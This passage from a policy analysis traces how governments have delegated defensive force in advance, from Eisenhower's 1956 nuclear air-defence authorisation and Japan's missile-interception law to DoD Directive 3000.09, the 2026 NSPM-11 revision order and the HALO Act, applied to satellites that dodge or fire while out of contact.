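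The risk of escalation also raises L. A state that loses a warning satellite may retaliate, or may prepare to use its own missiles because it can no longer see an attack coming. The owner cannot measure this risk or the risk that a dodge will alarm another state, but it can reduce the second by restricting the satellite to burns that keep it clear of other states' satellites.

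## Orders and laws that delegate a defensive response in advance

Governments have signed advance permissions without good estimates of any of these quantities. In the best-documented case, President Eisenhower authorised the US armed forces in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft, under specified conditions, without asking him first. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the authorisation covered the United States, its territories and the air defence identification zones off its coasts, where aircraft had to identify themselves.

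A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, had recommended this in February 1955. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) quotes the panel's call for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel wanted the defence to attack bombers as soon as a warning system identified them, while far from their targets. Supporters of nuclear warheads argued that the large blast would make up for poor aim.

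Defenders had more time to respond to a bomber than to a missile. A bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, and the interceptors on the highest alert could take up to five of those minutes to take off. Someone might have reached the president by telephone in the time left, but only if they could find him and the lines still worked.

General Earle Partridge, who headed the Continental Air Defense Command, told a magazine in September 1957 that the president had approved the use of any weapon available "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". Whether weapons could be used therefore depended mostly on the definition of "hostile".

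### How an aircraft became hostile

Partridge's command issued its definition on 13 May 1957, with the approval of the State and Defense Departments. According to NORAD's *Historical Summary July 1956*, a history by the joint American and Canadian air defence command, an aircraft was hostile if it committed a hostile act and presented a clear and present danger to US security. A commander could also declare an aircraft hostile before it had attacked anything. It had to present the same danger, lack a proper flight clearance and meet any one of five conditions:

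1. It carried the military markings of a known enemy, or of a nation causing an air defence emergency.
2. Someone saw it in a coastal zone on a course that would take it over the continental United States.
3. It failed to meet the identification standards after a yellow warning (attack probable) or a red one (attack imminent or under way).
4. The movements of incoming aircraft showed beyond reasonable doubt that an attack was in progress, and this aircraft seemed to be part of it.
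5. Intelligence indicated that aircraft or other weapons were on their way to attack, and this aircraft seemed to be part of that attack.

A radar operator with a list of flight plans could check the second and third conditions. Checking the first required a pilot close enough to see the markings, and the fourth and fifth required someone to judge the whole situation. The "clear and present danger" requirement applied in every case but had no measurable criterion.

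An aircraft had to meet only one of the five conditions, so each added condition could catch more aircraft, including harmless ones. Requiring a machine to check that several conditions all hold has the opposite effect. Suppose that each condition caught half of all real attackers and 2 per cent of harmless flights, and that their errors were independent. Together, the five would catch 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, of attackers, and 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent, of harmless flights, because they would miss only aircraft that met none of them. The requirements about danger and flight clearance had to screen out the harmless flights that were caught, and one of those two requirements depended on opinion.

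The rules defined engagement as any action to control a hostile aircraft, so declaring an aircraft hostile did not oblige anyone to shoot it down at once. Depending on the tactical situation, a pilot could use visual signals, radio calls and warning bursts, and destroy the aircraft if none of them worked. Each step gave the crew a chance to show that they were merely lost. A missile on its way to a satellite cannot respond to a warning, so a rule authorising a response to one has to rely entirely on tracking for evidence.

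For missiles and guns on the ground, the rules set four states of fire:

| State | What the units could fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons Free | Any target not identified as friendly |
| Weapons Tight | Only targets identified or declared hostile, or committing a hostile act |
| Discreet Fire | Targets that a commander assigned individually |
| Hold Fire | Nothing |

Units normally stayed at Weapons Tight. Hold Fire was a temporary state that let friendly aircraft through. If a director at a radar control centre ordered it, the division commander had to confirm the order immediately, or the units were automatically released from it. If communications in a sector failed completely, the local antiaircraft commander chose the state of fire. Both provisions made it easier to fire when a link broke, much as a satellite might be permitted to proceed with a burn after losing contact. The risk was far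 greater with antiaircraft fire, because many of the missiles had nuclear warheads.

Canada reserved more of the decision for senior commanders. Only the head of its air defence command or his deputy could order an attack on an unknown aircraft because of its behaviour, unless it committed a hostile act or the sector was under a red warning. Canada listed specific hostile acts: using weapons, opening bomb-bay doors on the way to a vital area, dropping parachutists except in distress, and laying mines. A machine could check for most of these more easily than for "clear and present danger". But a bomber opens its doors shortly before it drops its bombs, so waiting for that act would have left little time to stop it.

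The two allies also used "engagement" differently. For Canadians it meant shooting an aircraft down or trying to, while for Americans it included a radio call. Their fighters operated over each other's territory under the host's rules, so pilots who crossed the border had to remember which definition applied. American missile units near the border needed a Canadian sector commander's consent to fire over Canada, normally for each target.

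A proposal for Britain divided the decision to fire between two governments. Herter (1959), the US secretary of state, recommended in a letter also signed by the defence secretary that nuclear air defence weapons be allowed to be used with the Royal Air Force once it had declared a target hostile and the American commander in Europe or his representative had confirmed this. A second check takes time but prevents some mistakes, though fewer if both officers are looking at the same radar picture.

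At Thule, an American base in Greenland, communications with the division commander were unreliable. A local deputy could therefore authorise engagement, but only after making every effort to reach his superior "within a reasonable time". The rule did not define this period. NORAD records that these were temporary rules from December 1953, which neither the State Department nor Denmark had approved. They were still in use at the end of 1957.

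### What counted as an attack

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation that added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. In *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, Wellerstein (2020) summarises a draft from that February, which ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

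The new authority could not take effect until the president approved detailed instructions, which took until late 1959. Lay's review of the August 1958 draft shows part of the difficulty. The draft defined an attack as a hostile assault large enough to pose "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or to any large American force. One of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. Lay observed that one submarine was presumably enough evidence of hostile intent to fit the definition. A commander in a hurry would probably have relied on the example, which was much easier to apply than the definition and set a much lower threshold.

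The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether it might instead come from a Middle Eastern country during fighting there. He also questioned the permission to strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. With long-range weapons, he wrote, such a defence could become equivalent to retaliation. Commanders could thus have gone beyond defence while following the text exactly.

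*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the version that followed. Its triggers included a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an attack on a major American force, and a major assault on an area abroad that such forces occupied. Apart from the mention of missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. The American commander in Europe could therefore have answered an overwhelming conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

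Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He remarked that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He intended only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also told the Pentagon's deputy head to brief the commanders in person so that they would agree on both the letter and the spirit of the text, evidently because he did not think the letter was enough.

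The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the bomber force, made the delegated authority effective only until he could communicate with the president or whoever was acting for him. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required its recipient to identify every possible means of communication in advance. He had to establish that communications were impossible before he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. If he retaliated, he had to alert his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached the target area.

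Much of both memoranda is still classified, and the missing passages may have required further evidence of an attack. Taken alone, the Atlantic provision treats silence as a sign of war, although a technical failure can also cause silence. A satellite's designer faces the same problem with jamming. If a lost link counts as part of the evidence of a coming attack and also removes human control, one faulty receiver can both contribute false evidence and remove that control. It is safer to let a lost link determine who acts, and to require separate evidence of a threat.

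By 1964, according to a National Security Archive commentary, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. For other attacks, they had to make every effort to consult him, as long as doing so did not endanger their commands. In an emergency, they could strike Soviet forces that attacked American troops abroad, but they could not automatically strike the Soviet Union itself. Presidents thus gave commanders the most freedom where time was shortest and targets were furthest from civilians. Eisenhower called advance authority of that kind "a very much less serious matter".

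### The written authority in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet bombers in Cuba could have reached Florida, which had no antiaircraft missiles. John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, sent a battalion of Nike-Hercules missiles there. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart considered it imperative to use nuclear weapons if bombers came from Cuba, and he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the rules overrode his existing authority to do so.

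The Joint Chiefs kept the Florida defences non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack, an exception that resembles the fourth condition in the 1957 rules. A reader of Eisenhower's authorisation alone would have expected nuclear weapons over Florida, but the people in charge narrowed the permission as soon as they thought someone might use it.

Gerhart also told them that most Nike-Hercules units elsewhere had no conventional warheads. In reply to a query from the Joint Chiefs' war room, the Army said that 34 sites had two each, a total of 68, which was fewer than the 72 on the train to Florida. A nationwide order to use only conventional weapons would have left most of these missiles useless. A satellite can likewise be left unable to respond if its rules permit only small burns but its thrusters or fuel suit a different manoeuvre.

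In October 1958, after a newspaper repeated Partridge's account of his authority, the Pentagon pointed out that it had already withdrawn permission to discuss the subject. Partridge replied that he had disregarded that message because it was unclear whether it applied to his command. The deputy defence secretary sympathised, and the Pentagon issued more precise rules. The only harm was publicity, but a vague message cancelling permission to fire could have failed in the same way.

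No bomber attack ever tested the air defence rules. The documents show fairly well what Eisenhower wanted, but not how many harmless aircraft tired officers would have declared hostile, or whether every commander accepted the limits. None of the declassified triggers covers destroying Soviet planes on the ground as they mass for an attack, but Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, recount that Curtis LeMay, who then led the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would do so.

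### Delegating under time pressure

Feaver and Geers describe three conflicting demands on nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when the president wants them, never go off without authority, and stay under unusually strict civilian control. Delegating in advance helps meet the first demand but makes the other two harder to meet. A commander who may act when nobody else can be reached must already hold everything needed to give a valid order, so a technical lock that requires a code from Washington would defeat the purpose. But without such a lock, the commander could also give an unauthorised order that everyone below him would mistake for a real one.

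Feaver and Geers still prefer advance delegation to the alternatives. The constitutional line of succession could be too slow in a nuclear war, and few of the people on it would be ready to run one. Passing command down through the military could produce several acting presidents as communications links failed and recovered. Delegation leaves legal authority with the elected president, who can make the delegation as narrow as he likes and revoke it once communications return. Feaver and Geers admit that revoking it would be difficult during a fast-moving crisis.

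The case for delegating authority in advance is arguably much stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to work and whose unauthorised use may do less harm. Nuclear air defence missiles would have exploded mainly in American and Canadian airspace, whereas an offensive strike would have hit enemy territory and increased the pressure to escalate. The defensive missiles still endangered allies on the ground, and Eisenhower was personally involved in dealing with that problem.

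Feaver and Geers then apply the argument to cyberattacks, which can do their damage before a commander has collected any evidence. Here, the useful form of advance delegation may be to authorise a machine to respond automatically. They think this authority should be easy to grant for defensive actions because blocking malicious code, unlike retaliating, does not require knowing who sent it or why, which can take years to find out.

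Evasion has the same advantage, but the comparison is weaker because every manoeuvre uses fuel, whereas a computer can block a file thousands of times a day.

Feaver and Geers also warn that it is hard to write precise conditions for surprises. New cyberattacks keep appearing, so they suggest that advance authority to respond to them might have to be more flexible than it was for nuclear weapons. Flexibility can let a person interpret an order, but for a satellite it has to mean a wider numerical limit or a longer list of manoeuvres, which somebody must still choose beforehand.

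### Japan's advance order against missiles

A missile from North Korea can reach Japan in about ten minutes, so in 2005 the Japanese parliament amended the Self-Defense Forces Law to authorise a defensive response in advance. The provision was originally Article 82-2 and became Article 82-3 when a later law on piracy changed the numbering.

Article 82-3 covers ballistic missiles and any other object, apart from an aircraft, that would cause serious harm to people or property if it fell. This includes failed satellite launchers as well as weapons, so nobody has to establish hostile intent while the object is in the air. The article also doesn't require a finding that an attack on Japan has occurred or is clearly imminent. Japan's Ministry of Defense explains that a separate law applies to such an "armed attack situation".

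If the defence minister sees a risk that such an object will come toward Japan, the minister can order its destruction with the prime minister's approval. The article also lets the minister give the order in advance in case an emergency leaves no time to obtain that approval, following emergency procedures that the ministry has drafted and the prime minister has approved. Units may then destroy an object that is actually flying toward Japan, above Japanese territory or the high seas.

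The minister must set a period for an advance order. An order issued by the ordinary route has no fixed period, but the minister must cancel it promptly, with the prime minister's approval, once the risk has passed. After any action, the prime minister must report the result to parliament without delay. The statute contains a trigger, a permitted response, a geographic limit, an expiry date and a duty to report, but leaves the technical detail to the procedures.

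Japan issued an order in March 2009, before a North Korean rocket launch. The rocket flew over northern Japan, and Japanese forces did not fire. Japan issued similar orders in 2012. North Korea had announced these launches, which gave ministers time to sign the orders. In August 2016 a missile landed without warning in Japan's exclusive economic zone, and the government then issued a standing order and began renewing it every three months.

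A repeatedly renewed order still has an expiry date, but the date no longer ties it to one launch. The signer of the 2009 order knew roughly when and where to expect the rocket. A minister who renews a standing order has no particular launch in mind and depends much more on the trigger being right. In October 2022 a North Korean missile again crossed northern Japan, and the Japanese forces held their fire because they judged that it would not cause damage there. Their decision fits the text, which concerns harm on the ground in Japan and not overflight alone, but it does not show how well the same people would judge a missile heading for a city.

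### Who may act in space

There is much less public evidence about American authority in space. Breaking Defense's *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming* relies on more than a dozen current and former officials and outside experts because the orders are secret. It traces the president's control over anti-satellite weapons back to at least the Clinton administration. Presidents kept this control because a country that lost its missile-warning or nuclear communications satellites might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow.

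The national space policies of 1996 and 2006 said that the military would deny adversaries freedom of action in space "if directed". The 2010 policy changed this to "if necessary", and the 2020 and 2024 policies kept that wording. The reason for the change is unclear, and the wording alone is too little evidence to conclude that commanders could now decide for themselves.

The officials said that over about a decade the government had gradually loosened its case-by-case control over some temporary actions, such as jamming satellites or aiming lasers at them. They did not report any loosening for physically destroying a satellite, and a former Pentagon official said nobody had delegated that decision before 2020. The officials did not specify what would trigger the delegated actions or explain how a president would withdraw the authority.

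Approval can also come through a war plan. John Plumb, who led space policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, explained that the defence secretary can approve a plan that includes specific effects in space. If the government later orders the plan into action, the commander of US Space Command can order those effects without further approval. Because this authority depends on a political decision to carry out the plan, it may work well once a war has begun, but it doesn't help a satellite targeted by the first missile.

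In its 2025 framework for planners, the Space Force argues for more freedom to act. It warns that tight rules will make Guardians, the service's members, depend on ever more approval and hesitate to act. It urges commanders not to write rules of engagement "so restrictive that they place friendly forces at unnecessary risk". The warning is reasonable, but it comes from the service that would gain the authority, and it does not compare the danger of hesitation with the danger of a mistaken attack.

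A rule can be both permissive and precise, such as "Burn at up to 50 metres per second if a tracked object will pass within 20 kilometres". Restrictive rules can also be vague, as "take appropriate action after consultation" is. A commander who wants a machine to respond faster needs to give it wider limits stated just as exactly, since looser wording helps little.

### Reversible actions and escalation

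CSIS bases its proposed split between jamming and destroying on whether the action can be undone. Either would remove the threat from a hostile satellite, but CSIS expects destruction to carry a higher risk of escalation. The decision to destroy might rest with the joint force commander, who is still well below the president, so the proposal would loosen control over both kinds of action.

Distinguishing weapons that destroy from those that don't has practical advantages. An operator who jams the wrong satellite can stop, and the owner can use the satellite again. A programmer can also easily sort a list of weapons into the two groups.

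Whether the damage is permanent is a poor guide to how another government will react. Historically, the fear of nuclear escalation came from what certain satellites do. Ten minutes of jamming against a missile-warning satellite during a nuclear crisis could frighten its owner more than the permanent loss of a satellite that photographs ports. The owner also cannot tell at first how long the jamming will last, and may have to decide what to do before it stops. Nobody has tested this in a real crisis between nuclear powers, only in war games.

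Evasion is also an awkward case. It is partly irreversible because the satellite cannot recover the fuel it burns, yet it will usually alarm other states much less than jamming, which is reversible. A permission would do better to classify each response by both its effect and the function of the satellite it affects.

CSIS recognises the special risk around missile warning. It also raises a problem of geography. Because satellites depend on ground stations around the world, a commander in the Middle East who disables a satellite service may have to act in another commander's region. Delegating to the lowest practical level could put two officers in charge of the same action, or one officer in charge of effects on another continent. CSIS wants the head of Space Command to lead in writing the rules, with the other commanders contributing.

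### Building authority into the satellite

None of these texts delegates a decision to a satellite. The Space Review argues that the Space Force should settle the question of delegation while it is still designing its next generation of spacecraft, because trying to change billion-dollar systems later would fail. It calls for an "authority architecture", a set of rules in doctrine and software that specify which decisions a machine may make, on what legal basis, and who is accountable for them.

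Under the proposal, the Space Force would first amend its doctrine to set the thresholds beyond which a satellite may decide for itself, and to assign responsibility for errors. Designers would then build in hardware locks and limits that check the satellite's decisions. Finally, the satellite would keep a tamper-proof record of every decision it made while out of contact, so that the chain of command could examine it later.

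The locks could solve part of the problem that Feaver and Geers found with nuclear commanders. A lock can check the action itself, for instance by blocking any burn above 10 metres per second or any path that passes close to another spacecraft. Such a lock needs no outside message, so a satellite that has lost its link could still make the permitted move, which it could not do if the lock required a code from headquarters.

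The Space Review does not give the thresholds, which are the hardest part. Assigning responsibility may also be harder than it sounds. If the satellite moves because a radar reported a false track, whoever signed the permission, the radar's operator and the programmer could each have followed their instructions. An accurate record would show the order of events but not which of them should have foreseen the mistake. People would read the record only after contact returned, so it could help improve the next permission but not stop a bad manoeuvre.

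The weapons that the United States disclosed in September 2026 make these gaps more pressing. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, quotes the air force secretary, Troy Meink, as saying that they can defend "the joint force against hostile adversary action", a phrasing he called "very well thought out". The joint force includes troops, ships and aircraft, so defending it could include acting against an enemy satellite that helps to target them, the case that CSIS found unclear under the rules of self-defence. The phrase does not specify what would trigger a response or which level of command could order it.

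Other governments will also have to consider the disclosure when they write permissions for their own satellites. If any approaching American spacecraft might be armed, a cautious owner has a reason to move sooner and on weaker evidence. An American inspection satellite making a harmless approach could then trigger a burn that nobody in either country had ordered that day.

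## Policy on defensive systems that act without a human decision

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that act without a human decision. It does not restrict an automatic burn by an unarmed American satellite, but it would restrict a satellite that fired at an approaching object. How strictly it did so would depend on the weapon and whether an operator could stop it.

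The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and made minor changes in 2017 and 2023, as Deveraux (2026) recounts in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose a target and attack it with no more help from a person after someone has switched it on. A weapon that a person watches and can stop is still autonomous in this sense. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a general class, like one model of aircraft, does not.

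An advance permission to fire would normally describe a class of targets. Someone who signs the rule "fire at any rocket whose predicted path passes within 20 kilometres" has not selected a specific rocket, so an armed satellite following that rule would be an autonomous weapon, however carefully the signer had worded the rule. If the permission named one rocket on one launch pad, the satellite might be semi-autonomous.

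The boundary is unclear even for ordinary ground targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

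The directive is much more exact about procedure. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The head of acquisition replaces the head of research for a second review before the weapon enters service. The reviewers check how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

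### Exemptions for fast defence

Under the directive, an operator-supervised system needs no senior review if it engages materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can handle individually. The exemption covers bases with people on them and crewed platforms such as ships, so the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify. The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds.

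Materiel means equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets does not qualify for the exemption. Incoming missiles and aircraft are both equipment, however, and the exemption does not distinguish between aircraft with and without pilots, so this limit may protect people less than it seems to.

A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it would let the Pentagon field an automatic gun to protect an uncrewed boat from a slow threat without senior review, while the same gun on a crewed ship would be exempt only against fast or massed attacks.

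It is unclear whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. The directive's definition of a "remotely operated platform" includes platforms in space, but the exemption does not use that term. A satellite may also fail the supervision requirement, because operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and they cannot do so while the satellite is out of contact.

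The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel does not require supervision. The exemption might cover jamming, depending on a separate directive about non-lethal weapons. If it does, the Pentagon would not need a senior review to field a satellite that jams a missile's guidance while out of contact, but would need one to field a satellite that fires a projectile in the same situation.

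| Satellite's response | Operator can stop it | Operator cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive manoeuvre, unarmed satellite | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |
| Evasive manoeuvre, armed satellite | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jamming a missile's guidance | Possibly exempt from senior review | Possibly exempt from senior review |
| Firing at a missile | Exempt if a satellite is a "vehicle" | Senior review |

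The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. This is reasonable if the aim is to control the use of force. But an unarmed satellite with faulty software could move into the path of another spacecraft, and the directive requires no testing to prevent that. The satellite's owner would have to rely on other safety rules.

An armed satellite is harder to classify. The exclusion for unarmed platforms does not cover it, but most of the directive's requirements concern selecting and engaging targets, which an evasive manoeuvre does not involve. The Pentagon may already have had to decide this for the American weapons now in orbit.

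### The duty to stop or ask

Systems exempt from senior review must still go through realistic testing and a legal review. They must also complete each engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a drone searching for a target, but a defensive system that stops may let the missile through. A ship's crew with 19 seconds to respond could perhaps give further input in time, but a satellite without a link could not receive any, so it would have to hold fire. The duty applies only to engagements, so the unarmed satellite could still dodge.

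The directive's definition of "failure" guards against too much caution. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive sets no figure for "acceptable", so each programme has to choose its own balance between false responses and missed threats.

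Changing a rule after approval can also take time. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Lowering the trigger distance from 20 kilometres to 15 would probably not require one, but adding approaching satellites to a rule written for missiles might. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

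### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI, and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and more use of commercial technology, but also requires systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable.

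The deadline was 3 September 2026. No reliable public report of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one or what it would change. The 2023 version is the latest known public text.

The memorandum allows very different revisions. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A strict revision could forbid a satellite from firing whenever operators cannot monitor it. A looser one could accept operators examining the result and correcting the software after contact returns.

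CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a reason for frequent updates in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a new policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Yearly reviews work much better for software that engineers can replace from the ground than for hardware limits, because a satellite launched with a lock that meets one year's policy may still be carrying it ten years later.

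The revision could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. An unarmed warning satellite that sent tracking data to an automatic interceptor might then fall under the directive. Its own evasive manoeuvres would presumably remain outside the directive, since they don't help strike a target.

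### Objections to a quick rewrite

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth. He feared that faster fielding and less testing would lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. The United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked how the revision would prevent these accidents and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

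Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the existing policy's review.

Gallego's worry about provoked accidents also applies in orbit. If an adversary tricks a US satellite into jamming a neutral country's spacecraft, that country has a grievance against the United States.

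Michael Horowitz, the former official whom the Pentagon had asked to update the directive in 2022, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in its weapons, and that the existing text could adapt to new technology. He still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require.

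In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also require a way to intervene or end an engagement, and records of how each system selected its targets. A House committee's version deferred more to the Pentagon. The intervention requirement would be easy to meet on a ship, but on an armed satellite it could mean paying for relay links that keep an operator in contact throughout the orbit, or disabling the weapon whenever contact drops.

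### A minimum time to decide

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement if the mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. The requirement would not apply to defensive systems that could not tolerate any delay.

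The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a new situation. ARI argues that people need roughly three seconds to build even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers in a laboratory simulation of automated cars, and the other dealt with identifying friend and foe in combat. A driver looks up at a road, a familiar sight, but an air defence operator has to interpret symbols on a screen and may need to check a flight plan or call another unit. Five seconds is therefore probably optimistic for the military task.

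ARI's own evidence from Patriot supports the same conclusion. ARI argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override the machine's recommendation, so manual and automatic modes do not meaningfully differ. An operator with a five-second window would have the same problem. ARI accepts that the window is only a lower bound and does not guarantee meaningful oversight, and that operators also need training and a display that explains the recommendation.

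The time budgets worked out earlier show where five seconds would matter. The last column gives the number of five-second decisions one person could make in a row.

| Case | Time budget, seconds | Left after one decision | Decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile to a satellite at 850 km | 275 | 270 | 55 |
| Missile to a satellite at 240 km | 35 | 30 | 7 |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 73 | 68 | 14 |
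| Sea-skimming missile, 850 m/s | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| Smaller fleet of orbiting interceptors | 0 | None | 0 |

There is time for a single five-second decision in every case except boost-phase defence with the smaller fleet. The delay makes little difference to a satellite. Starting a burn of 10 metres per second five seconds later leaves it 50 metres closer to its old path at the moment of impact. In boost-phase defence, five seconds would add about $5 billion to $8 billion to the cost of defending against ten liquid-fuelled missiles, if the cost of extra interceptors rose evenly with decision time.

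The number of missiles is a bigger problem for the ship than their speed. If four of the faster missiles came over the horizon together, an officer who spent five seconds on each would run out of time before approving the fourth shot. The officer could approve all four shots at once, but would have only a quarter as much time to notice that one of the tracks was a friendly aircraft. This is a good reason for the directive to mention saturation attacks as well as time-critical ones.

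The table assumes the operator is already at the screen and has a working link. For a satellite with no ground station in view, a five-second window could mean an hour's wait. ARI's rule would not stop such a satellite from dodging. The rule might not even apply to shooting down an uncrewed missile, since doing so would not normally kill anyone.

A commander's waiver would be a kind of advance permission. Someone would have to decide beforehand which missions it covered, what triggered it and when it expired. ARI does not specify those details, and a waiver that covered a whole campaign could make the exception normal practice.

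### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Tests could check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and reject a recommendation, but the bill does not require this check or set a fixed number of seconds.

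The bill repeats the directive's exemptions from senior review but narrows the one for bases and crewed platforms. If the area a defensive system can fire into includes a densely populated place or essential civilian infrastructure, the system would need the review. Reviewers would have to certify that the system can distinguish military targets from civilian ones in a crowded environment.

It is also stricter than the directive when communications fail. While its link was lost or degraded, a weapon on an uncrewed platform could select and engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An armed satellite that lost contact could therefore not fire at a missile that appeared afterwards, even if a signed permission covered missiles of that kind.

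A broader exception could lift this restriction. It applies if the time between detecting a threat and having to intercept it is too short for a person to authorise each engagement, and if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Systems used only against incoming munitions and missiles would then be exempt from most of the bill, including the duties to keep records and to stop when outside set limits, but the testing requirements would still apply.

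This exception depends only on how much time is available, even if nobody can use that time. At 850 kilometres, a person has enough time to approve a shot if the link works. If the link is down, the exception might still not apply, because there is enough time. At 240 kilometres, the satellite's owner could argue much more easily that the time was too short. The bill would therefore tend to give the satellite in the lower orbit more freedom, even when neither satellite can reach its operator.

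The word "exclusively" would probably also rule out a weapon that could both shoot down a missile and disable another satellite, unless its owner used it only to defend against missiles. A hostile satellite approaching slowly may not count as an incoming munition.

The exception may cover more than its drafter intended, because it lists "systems employed exclusively for the defense against" incoming weapons and then, as a separate item, "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafter presumably meant defence against drones, but the wording appears to exempt the drones themselves whenever the conditions about time and harm hold. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could resolve this by considering the exception's purpose, but software built from the literal text would contain the error.

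### The case for acting first

The military case for automatic action is strongest where waiting defeats the purpose of the weapon. ARI accepts that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and a platform that has lost its communications link may be useless unless it can continue alone. But ARI objects that mistakes are also most dangerous in those conditions, because nobody can step in.

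Much of that objection concerns machine learning. ARI distinguishes older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace, from models whose behaviour can change unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data. A missile-evasion rule can also be a fixed if-then rule. It may still be wrong, but engineers can identify exactly which condition caused a false response.

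Commanders also want fewer delays before a system reaches them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a memorandum of 28 September orders approving offices to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. One aim is to cut the time it takes to approve tested systems for military networks from months to days or weeks. This could get a defensive system to a base sooner, but it would not give the crew more time once a drone appeared. Treating delay as a risk is sensible as long as the same office also counts the risk of approving a system that fires at the wrong aircraft.

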